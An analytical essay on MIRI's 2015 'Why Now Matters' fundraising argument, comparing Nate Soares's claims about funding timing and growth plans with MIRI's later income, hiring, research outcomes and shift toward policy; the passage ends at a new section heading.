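# MIRI's 2015 "Why Now Matters" argument and growth plans, compared with what happened

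## What Soares argued in July 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. In 2015 its staff did mathematical research on making advanced AI safe. They worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially ones smarter than people, pursue what their makers intend. On 20 July 2015, seven weeks after becoming executive director, Nate Soares argued in a short MIRI blog post, *Why Now Matters*, that a donation to MIRI that summer would be worth much more than one made five years later. His reasons were that large funders were probably on their way and that researchers had not yet settled how to do the work.

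Until 2012, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it then sold the conference, took its present name and, from 2013, shifted effort from outreach toward mathematics. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director throughout that change. In *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) told supporters that he was leaving for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and that Soares, a MIRI research fellow, would replace him on 1 June.

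MIRI's mathematical research agenda, known as agent foundations, concerned reasoning, decision and self-reference in idealised agents rather than any particular machine. For example, Soares took questions on 11 June on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money or careers. He wrote that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to program a machine that reliably pursued a goal as simple as producing as much diamond as possible. MIRI wanted to develop the theory of such a program first. It deliberately avoided working on the safety of present-day systems because, according to MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015), that area was more crowded and the work would probably happen anyway.

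### The twelve months before

Soares thought the field of AI alignment had changed within a year. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, posted on 16 July, he estimated that fewer than five people had worked on it full-time in mid-2014. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had just published *Superintelligence*, a book on what could go wrong with machines smarter than people. A year later, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were recommending the book.

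He placed the turning point in January 2015, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the new Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought together AI researchers from universities and industry with people who studied long-term risk. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (FLI, 2015) lists talks by Musk, Bostrom and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, sat on a panel about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might improve itself very quickly. Soares had expected to spend the trip answering objections to the claim that superintelligent machines are dangerous, but he reported a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead. The organisers admitted no press and kept the talks confidential, so this is one participant's memory of the mood. Two of the conference's four themes, the economy and the law, had little to do with MIRI's concerns.

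An open letter followed, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The accompanying document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), suggests what that research might be. Its short-term half covers jobs and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the verification and security of software. Its long-term half covers systems that rewrite themselves, machines that have reason to avoid a shutdown, and the difficulty of giving a machine values that nobody can write down in full. Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time the document appeared in *AI Magazine*. On its fundraiser page, MIRI (2015) claimed that a "significant portion" of the document was drawn from its work. That is fair only for the long-term half, which cites several papers by Soares and his colleagues,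 since the short-term half cites none.

On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for a research programme that FLI would run, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). About 300 teams applied, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) puts their requests at about $100 million in total. On 1 July, Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that sum because it judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Then a young grantmaker, it later became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

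So applicants got roughly seven cents for each dollar they asked for. That ratio alone overstates how scarce money was, since many of the 300 proposals were presumably weak. Open Philanthropy's staff found clearly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate had led them to expect, but they still found more good work than the available money could fund.

MIRI won $299,310. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, $250,000 of this was for its own research over three years, and $49,310 was for AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the likely effects of advanced AI. MIRI researchers also shared in two grants awarded to other people, one on learning human preferences from flawed human behaviour and one on self-reference in theorem-proving software. The research money was the fourth-largest project grant of the round and came to about $83,000 a year. GiveWell's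 *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million, so the research grant covered about a twelfth of it a year.

### How the fundraiser worked

In earlier summers MIRI had run matching fundraisers, in which large donors pledge money on condition that smaller donors give too. GiveWell staff and others had questioned the method, and MIRI conceded that most of its large donors were happy to give regardless. MIRI dropped the match in 2015, and Soares (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, that the donors who would have put up matching funds gave directly instead.

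MIRI set five targets for a six-week fundraising drive instead of a single goal, each with its own plan, and let donors decide how fast it should grow: $250,000 ("continued growth"), $500,000 ("accelerated growth"), $1.5 million ("taking MIRI to the next level"), $3 million ("bolstering our fundamentals") and $6 million ("a new MIRI"). "Why Now Matters", published on 20 July, was the fourth of thirteen posts in which MIRI explained itself between 1 July and 28 August. In other posts, Soares and his colleagues argued that smarter-than-human AI is dangerous and that MIRI's research bears on the danger. In "Why Now Matters", Soares took both points for granted and argued about timing.

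### The argument

Soares did not number his steps. Set out in order, with his own hedges, they run as follows.

1. Big funders will probably arrive within five years. Soares saw a "decent chance" of this. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American academic research, looked as if it might start to fund AI safety, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook, already had some money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.
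2. A dollar is therefore scarcer now than it will be later, and worth more. MIRI could grow steadily on what it had, but more slowly than Soares thought healthy.
3. Researchers have "relatively little consensus" on how to approach the problem, which leaves room for those who work on it early to help set the field's direction.
4. MIRI is unusually well placed to do this, because its people have thought about the problem for a long time.
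5. MIRI will likely expand at some point. If it starts in 2018 instead of 2015, it is "plausible" that it will already have missed "a number of big opportunities".

Soares concluded that donors should give now. He said he would "very likely" take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years.

Soares counted two reasons, either of which could fail without the other. The first two premises concern the value of money. The other three concern a period in which a small group could still influence the methods and agenda of a whole field.

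Soares thought it "quite possible" that significant public funding would flow into the field within a few years, but also "quite possible" that it would not, or that it would go "to all the wrong places", as he thought had happened with nanotechnology. If he had to bet, he would bet on funding becoming much easier to find. He said the field "may even be funding-saturated" in a few years, meaning that it would already have enough money for its best available work and more would add little.

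He did not explain the remark about nanotechnology. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) later described troubles in that field that gave reason for worry. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology went to the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged chemists in neighboring fields. The resulting quarrel plausibly stunted the field.

The hedge about misdirected money affects the argument more than Soares acknowledged. A later dollar loses value to MIRI only if the new funders pay for the kind of work MIRI wants done. If they spent large sums on something else, MIRI would be as short of money in 2020 as it was in 2015, and the second premise would no longer follow from the first. The window of opportunity would matter more, however, because early influence might have sent the money somewhere better.

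Soares said he feared that the interest Musk, Bostrom and others had stirred up might all go into short-term projects, such as safer drones and driverless cars, with no thought for long-term risks that people understood less well. The fear was reasonable in 2015, since self-driving cars and autonomous weapons were already in the short-term half of the research priorities. Eight days later, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the momentum might also dissipate over the next few years.

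The fourth premise matters most to a donor, since the first three would equally support a gift to anyone else doing early work on alignment. MIRI argued that there was hardly anyone else. FLI's grants paid individual researchers for discrete projects, and MIRI knew of no other organisation that even claimed to specialise in early technical research on alignment. Universities were not about to fill the gap either. In another post in the series, "What Sets MIRI Apart?", MIRI wrote that artificial general intelligence had until recently been "a taboo topic of sorts" among academics, and that most of them still preferred to improve practical systems.

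Some readers were skeptical of MIRI. Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, accepted that AI was a real concern but had "no idea whether MIRI are the right people to work on it". Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, pointed to MIRI's self-published papers and asked what it would do that Google, with far more money and practical experience, would not. MIRI replied that it had published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014. It also admitted that detailed independent assessments did not yet exist, that authoritative ones would probably take a year or two, and that donors who wanted them should wait.

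That advice is candid, but it is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise. A donor who waits two years for the academic verdict gives in 2017, when, according to Soares, much of the opportunity may be gone. Donors who gave in 2015, before that verdict, had to rely largely on trust.

Another difficulty with the argument is that, when the right direction is unknown, a group with a finished agenda and an early start may lead the field astray. The third and fourth premises are equally true whether it leads the field well or badly. Open Philanthropy came close to making this point in its account of the FLI grants. Its staff agreed with Soares that nobody had settled on a method, but they drew a different lesson. They thought it was too early to be confident about which lines of research would turn out to matter, and they hoped the grants would widen the range of approaches.

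### How far to trust an appeal

Soares was asking for money, so he had an interest in the conclusion. When he introduced himself to MIRI's supporters, he had named growing the research team as one of his top priorities. That same summer, staff at Open Philanthropy, a funder, described the general problem, saying that the wish to raise funds had at times got in the way of clear communication in their dealings with FLI.

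On 11 June, when Soares was not running a fundraiser, someone asked him whether people or money held MIRI back more. "Right now we're talent-constrained," he answered, though he expected to hire several researchers and thought it "pretty likely" that money would be the constraint again by the end of the year. "Why Now Matters", published in July, mentions only the shortage of money, but MIRI had made progress on hiring by then. *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) describes the research team growing from three to five by September, with enough reserves to operate for about a year without new income. The two statements are therefore consistent, but MIRI was not in distress and was asking for money to grow faster.

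Soares expressed the most uncertainty in the same session, where his expectations for the next five years ranged from interest in AI safety proving to be a passing fad to "billions of dollars flowing into the field". The July post reduces the pessimistic end of that range to a parenthesis about public funding. He seems to have been selective in the way advocates ordinarily are, so he was probably less certain than the post suggests.

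But MIRI's funding forecast predated the fundraiser. In January, shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, MIRI had concluded that money for the field was about to increase and had begun preparing to grow. Sharing this forecast also risked discouraging donors, who may well have thought that the big funders could cover MIRI's needs. Soares's interest in raising money is a reason to examine his premises more closely, but it doesn't make them false, and he attached dates to some of them, which makes those easier to check.

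The record shows whether very big funders entered the field by July 2020, how much MIRI grew, and what direction alignment research took, though people can disagree about who set that direction. Nobody can look up how things would have gone had MIRI raised far more in 2015 or started to expand in 2018. The fifth premise is entirely about such hypotheticals, and because it includes the word "plausible", Soares could hardly turn out to be wrong. The claim that an early dollar was worth more than a late one can't be checked directly either, because only one of the two dollars is ever spent. The available evidence is indirect, such as whether researchers elsewhere took up MIRI's problems, and whether MIRI did anything with the early money that a later start would have ruled out.

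## Whether money was worth more in 2015 than in 2020

Soares's preference for $10 million at once over $20 million in five years implies that he discounted later money by at least 14.9% a year, the rate at which a sum doubles in five years. Ordinary investment returns account for less than half of that. At 7% a year, $10 million would grow to about $14 million in five years, and the $20 million he would have turned down is 43% more.

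Both sums were very large for MIRI. Bourgon (2016), its chief operating officer, reported 2015 contributions of $1,584,109, so $10 million was more than six years of contributions at that rate. MIRI would have spent most of such a gift in 2017 or later, and a researcher's salary in 2018 buys the same research whether the donor gave in 2015 or 2018. An early gift mainly adds security, because MIRI could have promised people jobs and stopped raising money.

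In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending time on fundraising and would put any further money into prizes for open technical questions. One year's budget plus the reserves comes to $9–12 million, so a gift of $10 million would have taken MIRI roughly to that point, and a second $10 million would have been worth less to him than the first. Some of his indifference to the extra $10 million therefore reflects MIRI's size rather than the date. A donor could not infer from it that $100 would do as much in 2015 as $200 in 2020.

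### MIRI's income after 2015

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles the organisation's tax filings, lists these contributions:

| Year | Contributions |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.58 million |
| 2016 | $2.28 million |
| 2017 | $5.85 million |
| 2018 | $5.52 million |
| 2019 | $4.55 million |
| 2020 | $7.63 million |
| 2021 | $25.77 million |
| 2022 | $1.60 million |
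| 2023 | $1.20 million |
| 2024 | $0.60 million |

Soares was right that funding would become easier to raise, at least for MIRI. MIRI (2017) reported raising $2,285,200 in 2016, including $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. The large increase came in 2017. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI announced that Open Philanthropy would give it $3.75 million over three years, on condition that other donors supplied the other half of its budget. They did so easily because cryptocurrency prices were rising sharply. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), cryptocurrency made up about 42% of that year's contributions, but MIRI would have raised about $3.4 million without it, about 50% more than in 2016.

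In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant it had received, $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy over two years. Together with the rest of an earlier grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. In a year-end post, MIRI (2020) counted about $6.4 million in support for 2020. The tax filing has a higher figure, perhaps because it covers the whole year and follows different accounting rules.

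These figures support the forecast, but they also suggest that the shortage of 2015 was mild. Contributions from 2016 to 2020 totaled $25.8 million. Discounted at Soares's own 15% a year, that is worth about $16.5 million in 2015 money, well above the $10 million he imagined taking. In 2016, the year after he called for more money, MIRI also took in about $594,000 more than it spent.

MIRI's next windfall came in May 2021, ten months after the five-year period ended. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15.6 million and Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. Contributions for 2021 nearly equalled those of the previous five years combined.

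The low totals for 2022 to 2024 are weak evidence of how willing donors were, because MIRI was spending its reserves and ran no fundraisers. In its next fundraiser, in 2025, it sought $6 million and raised $3.4 million, $1.6 million of which was a matching grant (MIRI, 2025). Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). By then MIRI had turned mainly to public communication and policy, so these donors were funding different work from the mathematics Soares had been raising money for in 2015.

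### Which funders came

Soares had named two American public agencies, and neither made much difference to MIRI. The National Science Foundation posted its call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023, more than seven years after his post. Later that year NSF announced $10.9 million in awards. Open Philanthropy had put $5 million into the programme, so a good part of this public funding was philanthropic money. GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come* puts NSF's total AI funding for that fiscal year at over $800 million.

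DARPA moved sooner, launching programmes on explaining the outputs of machine-learning systems in 2016 and on defending such systems against deceptive inputs in 2019. Both were closer to the short-term safety work that Soares feared would absorb all the attention. Stuart Russell, already a DARPA grantee, also gained a large private funder. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) records an August 2016 award of $5,555,550 over five years to launch his centre at Berkeley.

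The very big funder was Open Philanthropy, which had already entered the field by July 2015 through the FLI grants. It made four general grants to MIRI between 2016 and April 2020: $500,000, $3.75 million, $2.65 million and $7.7 million, or about $14.6 million in all. In 2016 it also considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap, but decided against it because of doubts about the research. So for about a year, money was still not easy for MIRI to get, because the rich funder in the field preferred other work. Soares's argument did not address that situation.

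Estimates for the whole field show the same steep rise. Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives totals of $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. MIRI's income was nearly half of the 2015 total. For 2024, estimates in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* include $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Those three alone add up to about 25 times the 2015 total, but the comparison is rough because the two sources may define the field differently. One commenter's tally, which also counted spending by AI companies, came to $189 million.

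### Whether the field ever had enough

A few organisations did reach something like the saturation Soares had thought possible. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (2016) judged that a new research centre at Oxford, with $1.5 million from FLI, had enough money for at least the rest of that year. FLI itself later received a cryptocurrency donation with a nominal value of $600 million, and a commenter on the funding overview had the impression that FLI did not know how to spend it.

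The strongest evidence comes from MIRI itself, which held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020. It cited the strong support it already had and a research programme in transition after its main new line of work had largely failed. So MIRI had less use for an extra dollar in 2020, the year Soares had chosen for his comparison, than in 2015. That fits his conclusion, but he had expected abundant money to cause the change, and a shortage of promising plans was at least as important.

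The field as a whole has no such surplus. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, chose 60 of more than 800 proposals for the first grants of its Alignment Project, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. That is about 7%, compared with roughly 12% in FLI's 2015 round. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but applicants clearly had plenty of ways to spend money.

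Fundraisers have also kept making Soares's case. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a much later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that new donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which could make giving immediately especially valuable. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that the next few years might be "an especially important window of opportunity". The argument can be true each time it is made if the field's funding keeps multiplying, because money is then scarcer now than it will be a year later. Still, donors may reasonably grow wary of an argument that fundraisers can always make.

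### Acting early or waiting to learn more

A year before Soares, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord addressed the question more generally in "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk," a 2014 essay about when to work on threats to humanity's whole future. His main reason for delay was that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help. His reasons for starting early were that a field can change course more easily at the start, early recruits can recruit others, and some results have to come before others can build on them. He concluded that people should put more effort into setting the course and growing the field over the next decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later.

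Ord's essay seems to support Soares, who appealed to course-setting. But donations to MIRI mostly paid for mathematicians to work on particular problems, the kind of work Ord would have postponed. MIRI's best answer is that the mathematics was itself a way of setting the course, and that building a theory takes a long sequence of results.

In "Allocating risk mitigation across time" (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at Oxford, reached the simpler conclusion that, other things being equal, it is better to work on a danger early. His reasons were that nobody knows when a given danger will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. Early work should focus especially on the possibility that the danger comes soon, since nobody will have time to address that case later.

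A common model of diminishing returns has total benefit grow with the logarithm of spending, so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already being spent. By Farquhar's figures, funding was set to triple between 2015 and 2017, so a 2017 dollar would have been worth about a third as much as a 2015 dollar. Soares's estimate of the fall was smaller, a factor of two over five years. But the calculation assumes that the list of things worth funding stays the same. That list grew as researchers entered the field, so the real fall was smaller. Cotton-Barratt's emphasis on early danger also raises a problem for MIRI, because Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

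In "The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work" (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer considered how quickly funders should spend their whole portfolio, weighing investment returns against the need to build up research before very capable AI arrives. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, more than funders were spending at the time. The best rate depended heavily on when funders expected such AI.

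The main objection to giving early is that donors who wait will know more. One small donor who commented on "Why Now Matters" felt unable to judge MIRI's research and was inclined to give more once mainstream AI researchers had taken it up, but feared that the money would do less good by then. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded to similar worries that summer by pointing to indirect evidence, such as the leading AI textbook's attention to Yudkowsky's ideas and the support of Russell, Bostrom and other advisers. He also argued that money would speed up the research and its publication, which would give outside experts more to assess.

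A simple case shows how much the donor's doubt matters. Suppose MIRI's work is either valuable or worthless, and the donor will find out which in two years. Suppose also that the donor has a fallback half as good as MIRI would be if its work is valuable. At Soares's discount rate, a dollar held for two years at 7% interest keeps about 87% of its value. If that loss applies to the fallback too, the donor should give to MIRI at once only if they are already more than about 77% sure its work is valuable. Few outsiders in 2015 could have been that confident, even if they accepted all of Soares's claims about timing.

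The actual reviews of MIRI's work did not fully settle its value. Open Philanthropy's first review, in September 2016, about a year after Bensinger wrote, was largely unfavourable. In 2017 a well-regarded machine-learning researcher gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. That review was one of the main reasons Open Philanthropy raised its support to about half of MIRI's budget, although the funder remained "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". Donors who waited the recommended year or two would have learned things that influenced the field's largest funder, first against MIRI and then in its favour.

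## The growth plan and what MIRI did

Besides making an argument about timing, MIRI told donors in the summer of 2015 what it would do with the money at each of five funding targets. Soares (2015) reported that the drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, over $200,000 more than any earlier one. That met the second target but was $868,000 short of the third.

| Target | What MIRI promised | What happened |
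|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | One to three researchers on top of five, with a year's reserves | Reached; six researchers by the end of 2015 |
| $500,000 | About ten core researchers, one or two type theorists, visiting scholars | Reached; ten researchers only in late 2017, apparently no type theorist, a colloquium series in place of visiting scholars |
| $1.5 million | Active recruiting of top mathematicians, market salaries | Missed; MIRI did much of this from 2017 on |
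| $3 million | Conferences, retreats, programming tournaments, longer reserves | Missed; MIRI ran retreats anyway and in 2017 raised its reserve goal to 18 months |
| $6 million | New research teams with other approaches to alignment | Missed; MIRI opened a second research agenda in 2016 and further directions in 2017 |

### The team of ten

The promise of ten applied to the core research team, which included full-time researchers but not interns, outside associates or administrators. When the drive opened, that team was Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had joined in March. Jessica Taylor, who had just finished a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, started in August. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic trader, joined in September, and Scott Garrabrant joined in December after a mathematics PhD. Bourgon said the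 team doubled that year from three researchers to six, counting Soares among the original three.

The fundraiser deserves less credit for this than it seems to. MIRI could afford Taylor and Critch before the drive began, so the drive added at most one full-time researcher in 2015, Garrabrant. He had impressed MIRI at its summer fellows programme, three weeks of training in alignment research, and in 2016 he led the work on logical induction, which MIRI called possibly its most significant technical result. The donations were well spent if they made his hiring possible, but MIRI was running the programme before it appealed for money and might have hired him anyway.

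MIRI also used the money to start paying its research associates, who worked at other institutions and had mostly been volunteers. Two of them, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, later joined full-time.

On the last day of the drive, MIRI (2015) announced that a seventh researcher would join that autumn: Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In December he postponed the move until 2016. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) still expected him "at a future date", but he is not among the researchers it named as its 2017 hires, and he seems never to have joined.

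Growth slowed in 2016. MIRI spent the first half of the year helping its new people settle in, and the only researcher to start that year was Ryan Carey, a data scientist on a fixed term. In March 2017 MIRI had seven research fellows and assistant fellows. It acknowledged that growth had been somewhat slower than expected and forecast that it would have ten fellows within three to four months.

MIRI narrowly missed that date too. Four researchers had joined by July, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), but LaVictoire and Taylor had left, so the team had at most nine. Two engineers arrived before the end of the year. Figures from MIRI (2019) imply about eleven research staff at the end of 2017, so the team probably passed ten in the second half of that year. Soares had told donors that $500,000 would pay for ten "over the course of the year". MIRI took about two years to reach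 ten, and only if the count includes engineers it had hired for a different kind of research.

### Type theorists, visitors and journals

MIRI wanted type theorists because it hoped to study programs that reason about programs like themselves. As far as it knew, nobody had fully described a proof-checking language such as Agda within that same language. Such a description would have let its researchers try out ideas about self-reference in code instead of in equations on a whiteboard.

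An intern, Jack Gallagher, started on the project in August 2015, and MIRI held a type theory workshop in April 2016. It advertised the full-time post but prioritized other hires, and in March 2017 it expected to leave the post empty for at least another six months. It seems never to have filled the post. MIRI gained some of the expertise in 2018 by hiring Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell, who wanted to build languages that were fast and supported strong mathematical guarantees.

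MIRI had proposed a visiting scholar programme that would pay professors' summer salaries while they worked with its staff. In 2016 it instead ran a colloquium series with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and more than fifty researchers came for shorter stays. The speakers included Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society. The series reached far more people than the visiting scholar programme would have, but a professor who spends a whole summer on a problem is probably more likely to keep working on it back home, which was the aim of the original plan.

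MIRI had also aimed to publish a few papers in elite venues. Two appeared at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected meeting, and Bourgon judged this "moderate (but not great) progress". MIRI had told donors that a team of ten would be much better able to turn results into peer-reviewed papers. But by late 2016 Soares considered the time spent writing up results one of the year's main mistakes, and MIRI planned to do less of it.

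### Was money the limit?

Some readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of Soares's *MIRI fundraiser why now matters* (2015) doubted that MIRI needed the money. One wrote that MIRI could already run and grow but had "not enough money to grow even faster, and you call that a need". MIRI answered that Soares had not used the word "need" but that the summary was otherwise right. Another reader thought speed was the whole point, since a group that hopes to set a field's direction has to get there first, and advised MIRI to say so more plainly.

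Soares put the case more strongly eight days after the original post, when he wrote that MIRI's growth was "limited by how much funding we have available". But MIRI had already written that July that it could grow to only about ten researchers in the near term without a major increase in recruiting. Until then it had hired people who discovered its work for themselves.

Meeting the third target would have paid for that increase. MIRI planned to hire a recruiter with technical skills, give talks at universities such as MIT and Stanford, and offer market salaries. It said it had lost candidates who wanted to support a family on one income or to earn as much as their peers. So money could bring in researchers, up to a point, but only through a recruiting effort that MIRI had not yet built.

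There is a decent case that money did hold MIRI back through 2016. Research fellowships were permanent jobs, and one good summer fundraiser could not fund them for long. MIRI estimated in January 2016 that a team of about ten would require close to $2 million a year, so the whole $632,000 would have supported such a team for less than four months. In its winter appeal, MIRI (2015) said $450,000 would make it "much more confident" that its growth was sustainable, but it raised $328,148. Critch, who had just joined, wrote in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* (2015) that more researchers were in the pipeline if the funding held. The next drive, in autumn 2016, fell $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, although donors made up the difference by late December.

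MIRI did not spend all the money it had set aside, which counts against this case. Its 2016 budget was $1.825 million, including $150,000 for new researchers, but it spent $1.73 million. MIRI (2016) attributed the expected underspend to taking on fewer researchers than planned, though it described itself in the same appeal as "still fairly funding-constrained". A research centre at Berkeley had also awarded it $75,000 for a project with Russell, but MIRI could not fill the postdoctoral post in time and the project did not go ahead. By 2017 money was clearly not the constraint, since MIRI spent little more than a third of what it raised.

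MIRI probably gave the best explanation when it looked back on 2017. It had required agent foundations researchers to be an "extremely close fit" in research taste, meaning their sense of which problems matter and what a good answer would look like. Few people fit, and the newcomers who did still needed time to settle in. A much larger fundraiser in 2015 would have paid for a recruiter, better salaries and perhaps several more mathematicians, but it is hard to see how it could have produced a team of twenty doing the same work.

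### The expansion that came later

MIRI's research changed in 2017. That spring, its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence sooner than before, and that MIRI would explore new lines of research, much of it unpublished. MIRI wanted software engineers to build and test ideas quickly. That December, MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten more research staff within two years, mostly engineers, and said it would generally pay excellent candidates whatever they needed. It now expected to grow beyond the 13 to 17 researchers at which it had earlier planned to level off.

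This was roughly the recruiting drive described in the third target. MIRI named a head of growth with a central role in recruiting, and ran invitation-only workshops for engineers with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills (MIRI 2018). Applications to the summer fellows programme rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. In 2019 MIRI held eight all-expenses-paid workshops, each four and a half days long, and drew most of its hires and job trials from them.

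| Year | Research staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | $1.65 million |
| 2016 | 7 | $1.73 million |
| 2017 | about 11 | just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | about 14 | $2.8 million (forecast) |
| 2019 | about 19 | about $6 million |
| 2020 | 20 (February) | just over $7.4 million |

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counted three new research staff since the 2017 appeal and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. MIRI got eight, with a ninth due in February 2020. In December 2017 it had forecast a 2019 budget of $3.5 million if it made all ten hires, but it spent about $6 million after making slightly fewer. MIRI (2019) attributed most of the rise in spending since 2017 to its staff doubling, but spending nearly tripled in those two years. Engineers with experience at Google or OpenAI presumably cost more than mathematicians who had sought MIRI out. In 2020 MIRI also paid to move staff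 out of Berkeley because of the pandemic.

Soares warned in 2015 against leaving the expansion until 2018, but in effect most of it happened after 2017. The research staff grew by fourteen between the end of 2015 and February 2020, and nine of those fourteen came after 2017. Over 90% of the rise in annual spending also came after 2017. More money in 2015 could have brought forward the workshops and the higher salaries, but not the engineering work, because MIRI did not start that research until 2017.

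### What the expansion paid for

MIRI hoped its new research would find a basis for powerful AI that was easier to align than present-day machine learning and whose reasoning people could follow. Modern systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers step by step to improve performance, and the result is very hard for people to interpret. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI described the programme in general terms and urged engineers to join.

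At the end of 2019 Soares reported "steady progress" but was disappointed that so much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. MIRI still planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. A year later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some of the staff who had worked on it left, others tried to rescue parts of it, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI described these directions as its largest focus of the preceding few years. It spent a total of about $15.5 million across all its work in 2017, 2019 and 2020.

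Soares could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The answer matters for his 2015 argument. He lost hope partly because the work was slow, and he thought general AI might arrive before work at that pace could produce useful results. If slowness was the problem, starting three years earlier might have helped a great deal. If the theory was wrong, an earlier expansion would mostly have let MIRI find that out sooner, which would have been useful, but much less so than donors had hoped.

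In 2020 Garrabrant also published Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the associates MIRI had begun paying after the 2015 drive, worked with Alex Appel to develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true. Both are the kind of mathematics MIRI had raised money for in 2015, though neither required a staff of twenty.

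### From research to public argument

MIRI did not find a research programme to replace the one that had failed. In its year-end update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned toward communications and governance in 2023. Bourgon became chief executive that year. The new priority was to warn policymakers and the public about the danger and to "mobilize a response".

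When MIRI (2024) announced the new strategy, one sympathetic reader wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy and outreach. MIRI responded partly by hiring communications staff and building a technical governance team, which studies the technical side of regulating AI. Some of the mathematicians had to seek support elsewhere. In comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a researcher wrote that a network had sought funding for several former MIRI members and received relatively little, and that agent foundations research still had no new host institution.

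MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, more than three times its spending in 2017, and held $16.5 million in assets. Its stated purpose on that year's tax return, *Form 990* (2025), is still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. When it next asked for money, MIRI (2025) cited the governance team's work, Yudkowsky and Soares's book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the campaign to promote the book. A March 2026 copy of the staff page, kept by Longterm Wiki, lists governance researchers and communications staff. It also lists Sam Eisenstat, who joined in 2017 during the push for a team of ten and whose title is still "Research".

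## Whether MIRI could shape the field

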